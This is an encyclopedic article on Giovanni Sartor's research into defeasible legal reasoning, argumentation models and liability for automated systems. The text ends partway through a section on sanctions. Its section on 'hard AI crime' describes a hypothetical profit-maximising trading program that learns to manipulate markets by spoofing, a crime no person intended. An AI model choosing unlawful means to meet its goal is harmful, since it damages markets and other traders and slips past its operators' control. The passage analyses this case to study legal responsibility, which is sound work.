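# Giovanni Sartor's research on legal reasoning and the law of artificial intelligence

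## Sartor's posts in Bologna and Florence and his account of legal reasoning

Giovanni Sartor is an Italian legal theorist who works at the University of Bologna and at the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate and research institution in Florence. Researchers in his field, AI and law, build formal models of legal reasoning that a computer can run. They also study how the law should treat AI systems, for instance who should pay when one causes harm. Sartor has done both, and wrote many of the models with Henry Prakken, who works at Utrecht and Groningen. The models assume that most legal conclusions hold only until somebody produces a good enough reason against them. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible.

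### Career and institutions

Sartor was born in 1959 and took a law degree at Bologna in 1983 and a doctorate at the European University Institute (EUI) in 1987. According to the University of Bologna's *Giovanni Sartor* page, his thesis was on representing knowledge in legal applications of AI, which means writing down what lawyers know in a form a program can use. He then spent two years as an officer at the Court of Justice of the European Communities and six at the legal documentation institute of Italy's National Research Council, and held a chair in jurisprudence at Queen's University Belfast from 1996 to 1999.

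Bologna has a research centre, CIRSFID, which covers legal history, legal philosophy, sociology of law and legal informatics (the study of computing in law). Sartor directed the university's doctoral programme in computers and law from 2000 to 2007 and again from 2012. The EUI, where he has held a post since 2006, hosted projects on software for drafting legislation and on liability for automated systems, as well as summer schools on law and logic.

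The University of Bologna and Stanford Law School's *Giovanni Sartor* page both list Sartor as a full professor, while the European University Institute's *Giovanni Sartor* page describes both his posts as part-time. Both descriptions may be correct, since "full professor" is a rank and "part-time" refers to hours. The EUI says it renewed his contract until 2026, and the programme for the University of Bologna's *Final Conference* of another project, in January 2026, still listed both affiliations.

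The largest recent project to join the two institutions was CompuLaw, which the European Research Council funded with about €1.0 million for Bologna and €1.27 million for the EUI, according to the copy of EU project data on Opendata, web and dolomites. Its premise was that computer systems now act too fast and in too many places for people to check each action for legality. *Computable Law*, the project's report on CORDIS, therefore calls for law to become "an internal component of computational processes rather than only an external constraint". This meant translating legal norms into a form that software can process, designing artificial agents that take account of them, and building tools such as a prototype online system for legal argument. The project was planned to end on 31 October 2024, the date on the EUI profile. Stanford gives 2025, which fits the work itself better because the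 EUI's *CompuLaw Final Conference* marked the close of six years of research on 14 and 15 July 2025.

### Why deduction is not enough

An early way of putting law into a computer was to treat a statute as a set of axioms. Programmers wrote each provision as "if these conditions hold, this consequence follows", added the facts of a case, and had the machine derive what followed from both. Marek Sergot and colleagues did this for the British Nationality Act in 1986. One of their clauses makes a person a British citizen if born in the United Kingdom, on or after the date the Act took effect, to a parent who qualifies.

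The method works where there are many rules and nobody disputes them. Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, say such systems have greatly reduced two kinds of error in benefit offices, where officials often do not know all the regulations and cannot handle the complicated conditions in those they do know. But they object to deduction as a general account of legal reasoning. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so they use broad terms such as "duty of care" and allow open-ended exceptions such as "force majeure". Someone then has to interpret those terms in a particular dispute, usually while two parties argue for opposite readings.

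Sartor also raises a technical objection in *Argumentation in AI and law* (2025). In classical logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", a feature called contraposition. This equivalence reads oddly in law. Culpably causing harm generates a duty to compensate, but the absence of a duty to compensate does not generate the fact that nobody caused harm. The example shows little more than that the ordinary logical "if" is a poor translation of "generates" or "brings about", since a logician could use a one-directional "if" instead and go on deducing.

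Sartor gives more weight to a different property. Deduction is monotonic: whatever follows from a set of premises S₀ also follows from any larger set S₀ ∪ S₁. Adding information can give a reasoner new conclusions but can never take an old one away. Sartor's counterexample is a rule written for Prolog, a programming language that runs by logical inference:

*Murder ← intentional killing, not justification*

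The arrow stands for "if", and "not justification" holds whenever every attempt to prove a justification from the information in the program fails. Suppose the only fact in the program is that one person intentionally killed another. The program searches for a justification, finds none, and concludes that there was murder. If we add the fact that the killer acted in self-defence, and a rule that self-defence is a justification, the search succeeds and the program no longer concludes that there was murder. The original premises are all still in place and the first inference was not a mistake, yet the conclusion has been withdrawn, which cannot happen in a deductive system.

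It is not always legally correct to treat a fact as false because nobody has proved it, although doing so is convenient. Prakken and Sartor point out that where single and married people have different entitlements to a benefit, an office cannot assume that an applicant is single just because the file doesn't mention a marriage. The applicant has to prove marital status either way. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to decide, for each condition, whether the law presumes it or requires someone to prove it.

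Legislators often show that decision in their drafting. In an undated draft on defeasibility, Sartor sets out three ways of writing the same rule on damages. A statute can make people liable for damage they cause voluntarily "unless" they act in self-defence or out of necessity. It can state the liability in one sentence and the exception in another. Or it can list the absence of self-defence and necessity among the conditions for liability and add that courts must presume that absence. In all three versions, the claimant normally needs to show only that the defendant voluntarily caused the damage, and the defendant must raise the excuse.

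The draft also explains why people would reason in this way, using an argument from the American philosopher John Pollock. An agent has to form beliefs from a small part of what it could perceive, because it cannot wait for a complete picture, but it must also be able to take account of anything it might perceive later. Pollock held that the only way to do both is to adopt beliefs early and give them up when new information conflicts with them. Sartor (2009), in *Defeasibility in Legal Reasoning*, applies the argument to lawyers, who also have to cope with a complex and changing environment.

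### Writing every exception into the rule

Supporters of deduction reply that a rule with an exception has been stated incompletely and should be restated. For example, the rule "if A, then C" and the exception "if B, then not C" conflict whenever A and B are both true. Restating the rule as "if A and not B, then C" removes the conflict. The murder rule would then apply to intentional killings without justification, with "without justification" as an ordinary condition. Each time a court or legislature found a new exception, an editor would revise every rule it affected, and the law would remain a consistent set of axioms.

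Bayon separates two claims that are often made together: that legal reasoning has features that make it non-monotonic, and that classical logic is therefore unfit to formalise it. Critics have contested both. Proponents of the rewriting strategy mainly contest the second. They accept that law is full of exceptions but deny that these call for a new logic.

Sartor holds that a formal model should stay as close as possible to the language of the law and to the way lawyers argue. Thomas Gordon had taken the same approach when he designed Oblog-2, a legal reasoning system. Gordon explains in *The Importance of Nonmonotonicity for Legal Reasoning* that the system states general rules separately from their exceptions, partly because statutes often do so.

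Sartor's draft gives the example of a small code of civil liability. The first rule makes anyone who culpably damages another liable. The second exempts a person who was incapable at the time, and the third removes that exemption if the incapacity was the person's own fault. Later, a legislature or a court adds that incapacity from a chronic condition, such as alcoholism, does excuse. John has damaged Tom, and as the facts come in, the answer changes from liable to not liable, back to liable, and then to not liable again. On Sartor's approach, each provision stays as written and the new one is added to the rest. The rewriting strategy needs a merged rule, roughly that a person who culpably damages another is liable if that person was capable, or was incapable through personal fault and not through a chronic condition.

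The merged rule gives the same answers and is not hard to read, so with four provisions the case for keeping them separate is modest. That case gets stronger as a code grows, because one amendment can force changes in many places and the merged text matches no provision that a lawyer could cite in court.

Missing information is a harder problem for the rewriting strategy. If a court knows only that a killing was intentional, the rewritten murder rule yields no conclusion, because the absence of justification is now a premise and has not been established. The court could assume that absence until someone shows otherwise, but its verdict would then depend on an assumption that later evidence may remove, so the reasoning would again be defeasible. A defender of deduction can still say that such assumptions belong to the law of proof and need no place in the logic. That position is tenable, but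 it leaves much of what happens in a trial out of the model.

Sartor concedes that wording alone does not settle the matter. In a 1974 American case, Olga Monge challenged her dismissal from a job that either side could end for any reason. The judges kept that general rule but added that a dismissal out of bad faith, malice or retaliation is a breach of contract. Sartor remarks that they could equally well have rewritten the rule with an "unless" clause, and the parties would have argued in the same way, provided the clause required Monge to prove the malice.

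Legal principles can also conflict without either being an exception to the other, and lawyers argue about which should prevail. Sartor therefore describes a legal system as an "argumentation basis", a stock of materials from which people can build conflicting arguments, including arguments about which reason is stronger. His account still allows for revision, since legislators repeal norms and later norms supersede earlier ones. But it drops the traditional postulate that the law is consistent, so it needs a method for deciding which of the competing arguments wins.

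### The 2005 book

Sartor made this view of law part of a general theory of the mind in *Legal Reasoning: A Cognitive Approach to the Law* (2005). The 844-page book is the fifth volume of *A Treatise of Legal Philosophy and General Jurisprudence* (2005), by Pattaro, Rottleuthner and colleagues.

"Cognitive" here means that the theory begins with the individual reasoner's mind. For Sartor, legal reasoning is one application of a wider human ability to process information and reach suitable decisions. He sees reason as a "mental organ", like the faculty of language, that works on top of perception, habit and intuition, which do most of this processing unnoticed. Romeo (2006) quotes the line "Relying on reason alone would produce death or madness" in a long Italian review, *Il cognitivismo giuridico di Giovanni Sartor*.

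In the book, Sartor separates what he calls epistemic reasoning, about what is the case, from practical reasoning, about what to do. Epistemic reasoning takes a person from perceptions and existing beliefs to new beliefs. Practical reasoning ends in states that guide action, and it moves through four of them: liking, desire, intention and impulse. For example, someone who likes ice cream and believes that some is within reach comes to desire it. A good enough plan for getting it turns the desire into an intention to walk to the shop, and when the moment comes, the intention produces an impulse to get up and go.

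Sartor connects the two kinds through "doxification", from the Greek for belief. A person can turn an intention into a belief that the intention is worth adopting, or "binding", and can then handle it with the tools used for factual questions. In Sartor's example, Mary, a kindergarten cook facing an outbreak of food poisoning, decides never to serve uncooked food and to treat as uncooked anything not heated above 150 degrees Celsius. Before long, "this dish is uncooked" looks to Mary like a plain fact about the dish, although it rests on a decision about the children's safety. Legal statements are similar in Sartor's account. "Whoever causes damage must repair it" expresses a practical commitment, although it sounds like a description of a connection in the world.

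To explain what could make such a statement true, Sartor proposes that a normative belief is true when any rational agent would keep it after an ideal inquiry. He does not want obligations to exist the way stones do, or to depend on what people currently believe. He concedes in a footnote that reasoners with different starting points might reach different conclusions even after such an inquiry. This is a large concession, because people who disagree about law and morals often start from different places.

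The first part of the book, "Legal Reasoning and Practical Rationality", has thirteen chapters, which start with the individual mind and move on to groups, dialogue and the question of why law binds. The sixteen chapters of "Legal Logic" cover obligations, permissions, powers and the sources of law, and end with the logic of argument and with reasoning from cases.

Romeo's review covers the opening chapters but not the legal logic. Romeo expected the book to become a milestone. Jurists had long complained that AI research missed what is distinctive about law, and Romeo thought Sartor had proved them wrong. Romeo also thought Sartor had found a way to join natural law theory with legal positivism, the view that law is what human authorities lay down.

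Romeo's main objection was to Sartor's decision not to build the theory on probability. Sartor had given three reasons: reasoners seldom have the information to quantify their uncertainty, it is unclear what the probability of an intention would be, and people do not think that way. Romeo answered that if reason works on the output of fallible intuition, its results must carry some error, so an "optimal" normative belief can only be probably optimal. Romeo added that nothing prevents a hybrid of the two approaches. Later work supports this last point, since Sartor's own draft on defeasibility cites studies from 2012 and 2013 that assign a probability that an argument will survive attack.

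Romeo was also uneasy about starting from the mind, where it is hard to separate a person's own nature from the influence of the surrounding culture. Scientists who use defeasible inference check the results against the world, but Romeo saw no comparable test for normative beliefs. He cited the Nazi persecution of the Jews, which seemed rational to many people at the time. Sartor's ideal inquiry would presumably condemn it, but no one can carry out such an inquiry, so judges must rely on ordinary ones. Romeo called the book a strong but not yet decisive first step towards a cognitive science of law.

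## How the models decide between conflicting arguments and precedents

In the 2025 chapter on argumentation, Sartor sets out a compact method for choosing between conflicting arguments. The method simplifies systems that Sartor and Prakken began publishing in 1996, and its running example is a speeding fine.

### Arguments and attacks

The model starts from a stock of facts and rules. A rule has the form "if A, then presumably B", and Sartor calls it a warrant because it licenses the step from A to B. The simplest argument is a single fact or rule from the stock. We build a longer one by taking arguments whose conclusions satisfy a rule's conditions, adding the rule, and drawing its conclusion.

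Suppose a police officer, Tom, declares that Lisa was driving at 80 kilometres per hour. One rule lets us presume that a police officer's declarations are true, so presumably Lisa was driving at 80. Another rule imposes a fine of €100 on anyone who drives faster than 50, so presumably Lisa owes €100. A real officer would probably not state the second rule, but the model must include it because a program can check the step only by matching the facts against an explicit rule.

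An opponent can attack this argument in two ways. A rebuttal argues for an opposite conclusion, for example by citing evidence that Lisa was driving at 45. An undercutting argument concludes that one of the rules does not apply to the case. For instance, if Tom were proved to have been drunk on duty, we could no longer rely on his word, though we would have no reason to think that Lisa was driving slowly. Either attack can be made against an intermediate step, and if that step is defeated, every later step that depends on it fails too.

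When two arguments have incompatible conclusions, each rebuts the other. If someone shows that one argument has priority, the weaker one can no longer rebut the stronger. Sartor represents this as an attack on the weaker argument's rebuttal.

To decide between conflicting arguments, we label every argument and every attack IN or OUT. An argument or attack is OUT if an IN argument attacks it through an IN attack, and IN otherwise. Sometimes several labellings satisfy these conditions. An argument is justified if it is IN under all of them, defensible if it is IN under some but not all, and rejected if it is OUT under all.

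### Lisa's fine

Argument A concludes that Lisa owes the fine. Argument B concludes that she does not, because she had to speed to prevent a greater harm and necessity is an excuse. If either argument is IN, the other must be OUT. They cannot both be OUT, because then neither would have an accepted attacker and both would have to be IN. That leaves two correct labellings with opposite results, so both arguments are merely defensible.

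Under argument C, the necessity rule is an exception to the speeding rule, and exceptions take priority. Nothing attacks C, so C is IN and A's attack on B is OUT. B therefore has no effective attacker and is IN. B's attack on A still succeeds, so A is OUT. No other labelling is correct, so Lisa keeps her €100.

Then it emerges that Lisa was only hurrying to a business meeting. Argument D concludes that the necessity rule does not apply to business meetings, based on the values this reading promotes. D undercuts B. Nothing attacks D, so D is IN and B is OUT. A then has no accepted attacker, so Lisa has to pay.

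| Arguments in play | A: Lisa owes the fine | B: necessity excuses her | C: the exception has priority | D: a meeting is no necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | merely defensible | merely defensible | | |
| A, B and C | rejected | justified | justified | |
| A, B, C and D | justified | rejected | justified | justified |

In the text of his chapter, Sartor names A as the winner once C is introduced, and C as the target of D. Both are slips, and the chapter's own definitions give the results in the table. C remains justified to the end because necessity, when it applies, outranks the speeding rule.

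The priority in C depends only on the last rule in each argument, so the quality of Tom's testimony doesn't affect the strength of A. Comparing last rules makes sense for conflicts between norms, where lawyers ask which provision prevails. It is less convincing for evidence, where a chain of inferences is usually no better than its weakest step. ASPIC+, a more general framework that grew partly out of the work with Sartor, can compare arguments by their last rules or by their weakest steps.

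Sartor also assesses claims separately from the arguments for them. Suppose the police used two instruments, one of which reads 10 km/h too low, and nobody knows which one measured Lisa's speed. She was driving at either 80 or 90 km/h, and each speed supports an argument for a fine. The two arguments exclude each other, so neither is justified. But every correct labelling of the arguments accepts one of them, so the fine is justified.

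The definitions fail for one pattern. If three witnesses each testify that the next is unreliable, and the third accuses the first, no correct labelling exists. With no labellings to check, every argument in the graph is trivially IN under all of them and OUT under all of them, so it is both justified and rejected. The 1996 system avoids this by accepting arguments step by step.

### Ties and the burden of persuasion

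A judge must decide a case even when both sides are defensible. The law therefore places a burden of persuasion on one party, which loses if the arguments are in balance. In the model, a party meets this burden if its claim is justified at the end of the proceedings. Because A and B are tied, Lisa does not pay the fine if the police have to establish that she owes it, but she does if she has to establish the excuse.

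Labelling the arguments does not by itself account for the burden of persuasion. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues give an example from contract law in *Computational Models of Legal Argument*. An offer and an acceptance create a binding contract unless the person who accepted was insane when they accepted. In Dutch and Italian law, whoever pleads insanity bears the burden of persuasion, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the plea fails and the contract stands. In the argument graph, however, the arguments for and against insanity defeat each other. One labelling accepts the insanity and rejects the contract, so the contract is merely defensible and the plaintiff loses a case they should legally win.

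A model can repair this by counting a tie against whoever bears the burden. The plea of insanity then no longer defeats the evidence against it, and the contract becomes justified. But someone has to specify who bears the burden, because insanity's being an exception does not settle that. Self-defence is an exception too, yet in criminal cases the accused usually only has to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that there was no self-defence. Prakken and Sartor therefore argued in 2009 that a model applying a standard such as "beyond reasonable doubt" must also represent who has to meet it and at what stage.

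### Proof as a dispute

In their 1996 and 1997 papers, Prakken and Sartor turn the search for justified arguments into a game between a proponent and an opponent. The underlying definitions come from Phan Minh Dung, who had shown that one can evaluate arguments knowing only which ones defeat which others. In *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, Prakken recalls that he immediately recognised Dung's 1995 paper as a breakthrough and fitted his and Sartor's system to it. The system first accepts every argument that nothing defeats. It then adds every argument whose attackers are defeated by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until there is nothing to add.

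According to Prakken, the hard part was specifying when an attack succeeds. Roughly, a rebuttal defeats its target unless the rebuttal is weaker. The defeat is strict if the target does not defeat the rebuttal in return. Two equally strong rebuttals defeat each other, so neither defeat is strict.

Prakken (1998), in *Formalizing Practical Argumentation Lecture 3*, describes a two-player game for testing whether an argument is justified. The proponent opens with the argument at issue, and the players then take turns. The opponent must defeat the proponent's last move, while the proponent must strictly defeat the opponent's and may not repeat a move. A player who cannot move loses. An argument is provably justified if the proponent has a winning strategy, a way to win whatever the opponent plays.

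Suppose the proponent opens with A, the argument that Lisa owes the fine. The opponent can answer with B, because the opponent's reply only has to tie with A. The proponent's next reply must strictly defeat B, and the proponent loses if no available argument does. If D is available, the proponent answers B with D, and the opponent has no reply. Both outcomes agree with the labels. The result is different for the uncertain instruments. A proponent who relies on 80 km/h cannot strictly defeat the argument for 90, and the same problem arises for one who relies on 90. The older system therefore cannot prove the fine, even though Lisa would owe it on either reading. Sartor's 2025 definitions handle this case better.

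Prakken reports that the game is sound, meaning that any argument it proves is justified under the Dung-style definitions. He also reports that it is complete, meaning that it can prove every justified argument, provided that each argument has only finitely many defeaters. A finite collection of statutes and facts normally meets that condition. Neither result shows whether the rules in the collection state the law correctly.

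Lawyers also disagree about which rule is stronger, so priorities must be open to argument too. In the extended game, the opponent may attack without establishing any priority. The proponent must state any priorities a reply depends on, and may also answer an attack by adding a priority that makes the proponent's previous argument the stronger one.

Prakken's example concerns a house that is a protected monument. The proponent argues that nobody may modify it. The opponent replies that it needs restructuring, and that another rule permits modification in that case. The proponent answers that the first rule protects monuments, the second belongs to town planning, and protection rules outrank town-planning rules. The opponent points out that the town-planning rule is later and argues that later rules prevail. The proponent responds that the priority for protection rules is more specific than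 the priority for later rules, and therefore prevails. The opponent has no reply, so the prohibition stands. The parties end up arguing about which of two priority rules has priority. The logic allows them to continue to further levels, and they stop only when they run out of arguments.

### Turning a precedent into rules

When a court decides a case, it also shows which side's reasons it found stronger. In 1998 Prakken and Sartor used this to add precedents to their system. They borrowed the idea of factors, which are features of a case that favour one side, from HYPO, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley's program for arguing about trade secrets.

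Bench-Capon, in *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models*, restates the method in general terms. Suppose factors p₁ and p₂ favour the plaintiff, d₁ and d₂ favour the defendant, and the defendant won. The precedent becomes three rules:

- p₁ and p₂ ⇒ the plaintiff wins
- d₁ and d₂ ⇒ the defendant wins
- the second rule has priority over the first

New cases seldom match old ones exactly, so lawyers argue over whether to broaden or distinguish a precedent. Prakken (1998), in *Formalizing Practical Argumentation Lecture 5*, illustrates this with disputes over whether a taxpayer has changed domicile. One rule from a precedent treats a domestic company, a short absence and domestic citizenship together as a reason against a change. A party whose case lacks the citizenship can broaden the rule by dropping that condition. The other side can then distinguish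 the precedent with an undercutting attack, arguing that the broadened rule does not apply without domestic citizenship. The precedent can also contain several steps; here the court found first that the company was not domestic, and then that the domicile had changed. Bench-Capon and colleagues see a practical advantage in such steps, since a difference that matters to one issue need not stop a lawyer from using the precedent on another.

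Precedents often don't decide a new case. Suppose one plaintiff won with factors p₁, p₂ and p₃ against d₁ and d₂, and another lost with p₁ alone against the same two factors. A new plaintiff with p₁ and p₂ falls between them, and the method can present arguments for both sides without determining which side wins. With three factors on each side, Bench-Capon counts 64 possible priorities, and these two precedents determine only a few of them.

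Bench-Capon raises a harder problem about factors that come in degrees. Prakken and Sartor divided the length of a taxpayer's absence into "long" and "short", but the outcome may depend on where short becomes long. If the model uses the actual number of months instead, more factors no longer necessarily make a stronger case. A case with a 12-month absence and an extra factor for the plaintiff may be weaker or stronger than one with a 20-month absence and no extra factor, and only further precedents could settle which.

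### Hunters, ducks and fish

In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003), Bench-Capon and Sartor use the purposes that the law serves to explain why one set of factors should outweigh another. Their model treats a lawyer's argument as a theory of the earlier cases, and they test the model on three disputes over wild animals.

In *Pierson*, the defendant won after killing and carrying off a fox that the plaintiff was hunting on open land. In *Keeble*, the plaintiff made a living by luring ducks to a pond on his own land, and won against a defendant who maliciously scared them away with guns. In *Young*, both parties were commercial fishermen, and the defendant sped through the gap in the plaintiff's closing net and caught the fish. Bench-Capon and Sartor treat *Young* as undecided and let each side build a theory from the same four factors.

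| Factor | Cases | Favours | Value it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff did not possess the animal | all three | defendant | less litigation |
| Plaintiff was earning a living | *Keeble*, *Young* | plaintiff | more productivity |
| Plaintiff was on own land | *Keeble* | plaintiff | enjoyment of property |
| Defendant was earning a living | *Young* | defendant | more productivity |

The defendant in *Young* first cites *Pierson* to argue that the plaintiff did not possess the fish and so has no claim. The plaintiff answers with *Keeble*, where earning a living outweighed the lack of possession. On this theory, productivity matters more than avoiding litigation, so the plaintiff in *Young* should win too.

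The defendant could reply that *Keeble* depended on the combination of livelihood and land. This distinguishes *Keeble* but does not decide *Young*, where the plaintiff's livelihood still weighs against the lack of possession. To win, the defendant would have to assert, without any precedent, that avoiding litigation matters more than productivity.

A better reply is that the defendant was earning a living too. The defendant's rule then rests on two factors and promotes both less litigation and more productivity, while the plaintiff's rule promotes only more productivity. If both values are good, promoting both is better than promoting productivity alone, so the defendant should win, as the actual defendant did.

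No precedent supports the inference that a larger set of values is a better one. Bench-Capon and Sartor think the inference is reasonable in most cases, but they do not make it a general rule in the model, because promoting two incompatible values together may be worse than promoting one. The comparison also does not account for how much each decision promotes a value. In 2021, Sartor, Juliano Maranhão and Edelcio de Souza published a model that addresses this by giving values degrees of importance and letting factors strengthen or weaken a decision's effects on them.

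When several theories explain a case, Bench-Capon and Sartor prefer the more coherent ones, which explain more precedents, avoid contradictory preferences and use fewer factors. They offer no exact measure of coherence, and three cases with known outcomes are a weak test of the approach. Better evidence comes from AGATHA, a program that builds such theories automatically. Bench-Capon and colleagues report that its theories were better than hand-built ones and comparable in explanatory power to a leading program for predicting trade-secret cases.

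### The cost of formalising law

In 2025, Sartor judged that this research had produced important theory but no applications with a major impact on legal practice. He mainly blames the cost of formalising legal knowledge, a process that often gives "idiosyncratic or anyway dubious results". The systems that offices adopted, such as those for benefits and the tools for checking regulatory compliance that Prakken and Sartor describe, mostly work by plain deduction. One exception is the argumentation software that the Dutch police use at scale to handle citizens' reports of online trade fraud.

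Sartor hopes that large language models can extract premises and arguments from judicial opinions, put them into formal language and help evaluate them. They could also let people question an argumentation system in ordinary language. The language model would then do the difficult work instead of the lawyer, so the plan depends on how accurately the model interprets a case.

The earlier trade-secret program predicted 92% of outcomes correctly when people identified the factors by hand, but only 64% when another program, SMILE, identified them from descriptions of the facts. The reasoning part had worked well, so the drop shows that the difficulty lay in reading the case. SMILE dates from 2009, and language technology has improved enormously since, so the 64% figure is weak evidence about current models. In a 2023 study of forty cases on the right to a fair trial, a hand-built model likewise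 did well when people assigned the factors, reproducing 97% of the European Court of Human Rights' outcomes.

Predicting outcomes directly from the text, without factors, takes less work but typically gives accuracies of 70% to 85%, according to Bench-Capon and colleagues. Sartor also suggests adding an argument model afterwards to explain the predictions, but it will produce arguments for the wrong predictions as well. Accuracy is also an incomplete test of legal reasoning. In experiments with artificial data whose correct rules the researchers knew in advance, machine-learning systems reached high accuracy without always learning those rules.

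## Who answers when an automated system does harm

Sartor has also studied software that makes contracts, steers aircraft or trades shares for people, and who should answer for what it does.

### Contracts made by software

When a company lets a program order its supplies, the program may compare offers and accept one without anyone at the company reading the terms. Contract law normally requires an intention to make the agreement, but no person had an intention about these terms. In 2003 Sartor and the Norwegian lawyer Jon Bing edited a volume on such questions, *The Law of Electronic Agents*.

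In Sartor's view, the contract binds the company because it chose to delegate the task, even though nobody there wanted these particular terms. According to the 2020 article *Law and software agents*, supporters of this solution add that it gives users a strong reason to choose and monitor their programs carefully.

Delegation explains why the company must honour the contract, but not what happens if the seller gave the program false data about the goods. Fraud requires someone to have been deceived, and no person at the company believed anything about the goods. Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive automata and the law*, considers two solutions and rejects both. Lawmakers could remove mental concepts such as intention and mistake from the law, but people's sense of justice often depends on why someone acted. Or they could write separate rules for machines, which would complicate the law and treat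 similar cases differently. Sartor would rather interpret the existing concepts so that they also apply to some programs.

He takes the method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can predict a falling stone from the laws of physics and a lighter from its design. With a more complex system, we can ask what it is trying to achieve and what information it has, and assume it will act sensibly on both. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Giuseppe Contissa, a frequent co-author of Sartor's, points out that even a program's author often cannot predict its behaviour by tracing the computation. In *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management* (2011), Contissa therefore treats talk of a program's knowledge and intentions as a practical way to explain what it does. On this view, a court could find that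 the seller deceived the program and give the company the remedy.

One objection is that courts cannot observe mental states, so the law must be about behaviour. Sartor replies that courts constantly infer mental states from behaviour, for instance when they treat buying a gun as evidence of an intention to kill. Another objection is that the approach treats machines as people's equals. But Sartor gives the program no rights or duties, and uses its "beliefs" only to help settle what people and companies owe one another. The approach is enough for contracts, where a court mainly needs a workable account of a transaction, but blaming someone for a crime takes more than a useful explanation of their behaviour.

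### From tasks to liabilities in air traffic

Contissa and Sartor developed their analysis of liability in the ALIAS (Addressing the Liability Impact of Automated Systems) projects, which ran from 2011 to 2016 with funding from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The lawyers worked with specialists in how people use machines, because new equipment was about to automate tasks such as keeping aircraft apart.

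The analysis first lists the tasks and who performs each one before and after automation. It then identifies the duties each party still has. Someone who no longer steers an aircraft may still have to supervise the system that does. Finally, it matches each possible failure to a form of liability. The table summarises the account of the main parties in *Liabilities and automation in aviation* (Contissa, Sartor and colleagues, 2012).

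| Party | Duty that remains | When liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or controller | supervise, report faults, take precautions | when negligent, though the employer usually pays |
| Airline or air traffic provider | staff and organise the service safely | for employees' negligence, and often without any fault |
| Manufacturer | supply a safe system with proper instructions | when the product is defective |

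As machines take over tasks, individuals have fewer chances to be negligent, and more of the liability falls on organisations. Contissa compares the user of an autonomous system to an employer, who pays for an employee's wrongs even when the employer could not have foreseen them. An airline that compensates passengers can try to recover the money from a manufacturer whose product contributed to the accident.

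Operators can still be liable. In an invented case from the 2012 paper, a cargo drone loses contact with its remote pilot, lands by itself and runs off the runway into a building. The pilot is not negligent, because he reported the fault and took the available precautions. The controller is not negligent either, because he cleared other traffic away. He would have been negligent if he had simply trusted the drone, even though he could not steer it. The manufacturer pays if the drone was defective, and the maintenance firm pays if it serviced the drone badly. If nobody can find a cause, the company in control of the drone pays.

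The mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows how real courts have handled these questions. On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet collided there, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a device that warns crews of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend. It told the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The controller noticed the danger less than a minute before the crash and, unaware of what TCAS had advised, told the passenger crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, and both aircraft went down. (The 2012 paper has the two crews the wrong way round.)

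A machine had taken over part of the controller's task, but the pilots had not been told clearly which to obey if the machine's instructions conflicted with the controller's. A Spanish court found that the crew of the passenger plane had not been negligent. A relative of some of the victims killed the controller in 2004. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted three managers at Skyguide, the air traffic control provider, which for years had let one controller run two workstations on quiet nights.

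In 2010 a Barcelona court ordered Honeywell and ACSS, the manufacturers of TCAS, to pay about $10.5 million for 30 of the deaths, because their pilot's guide did not make clear that TCAS had priority over a controller. Starrantino and Finocchiaro report in *The Überlingen Case* (2012) that an appeal court then held the two companies exclusively liable and raised the total to $66.5 million. Spain's Supreme Court also found them liable in 2015, according to Emanuilov's *Autonomous Systems in Aviation* (2017).

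These outcomes fit the predicted shift from operators to organisations. But the Swiss judges saw poor management as the main cause of the accident, while the Spanish appeal judges attributed it to the product. A list of tasks and duties can show who might be liable, but not how a court will divide the blame.

Contissa and Sartor (2025), in *Liability and automation in socio-technical systems*, follow the same order of analysis: tasks, their redistribution, each party's liability, and an adjustment for the technology's level of automation. They end with the Legal Case, a four-step procedure from ALIAS for finding liability problems while engineers are still designing a system. It uses argument maps, related to the models Sartor built with Prakken, to explain the law to engineers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ALIAS II* (2016) reports that aviation experts tried the procedure on a new collision-avoidance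 system and on remotely piloted aircraft, and found it generally easy to follow and its recommendations useful. The project team moderated these trials itself, and the trials did not test whether the procedure predicts court decisions.

### Crimes that nobody intended

Compensation is often owed for harm that nobody intended, but serious crimes usually require intent, and an AI system might do something criminal that no person intended. In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) give the example of a trading program whose only goal is profit. It learns that it can move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone fills them, a practice called spoofing. A human who did this deliberately could be prosecuted for market manipulation.

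Older trading programs raised no special difficulty about who was responsible, because they followed their owners' instructions. After the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices, for example, investigators traced a spoofing program to Navinder Sarao. The new case is different because the program chooses the strategy.

Nerantzi and Sartor call an AI crime "hard" when the system selects its own means to a goal, no person takes part in its decisions, and no person intended the crime or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the offence requires a particular purpose, the system must also have acted with that purpose. For example, placing and cancelling orders is legal in itself and becomes spoofing only if the trader meant to cancel from the start. Nerantzi and Sartor think a trading program can act with such a purpose, because criminal law treats a person's chosen means as intended, along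 with the final aim.

But an intention does not make the program guilty. Small children can act intentionally too, and we don't hold them criminally responsible, because they cannot yet recognise and respond to moral reasons. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that a profit-maximising program has the same incapacity. The people behind it had no guilty mind either, so there is nobody a court could properly blame, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

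Some lawyers would close the gap in criminal responsibility by convicting the company, or by treating the release of an unpredictable system as negligence in itself. Nerantzi and Sartor do not rule these out, but they expect each to revive old disputes, such as whether a corporation can be guilty. The other option is to rely on civil and administrative penalties, which may be too small to deter very profitable crimes.

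Nerantzi and Sartor's solution is to stop looking for someone to blame. In their view, criminal law has not failed if no guilty person has gone free. But the legal system has no way to stop the next program from doing the same harm, which they call a deterrence gap.

### Sanctions as costs

To fill it, they turn to the economic theory of crime that Gary Becker proposed in the 1960s, in which a potential offender compares the gain from a crime with the likely punishment. Richard Posner added that the punishment should exceed the gain, because society wants no market manipulation at all, whereas it tolerates some pollution from useful factories.

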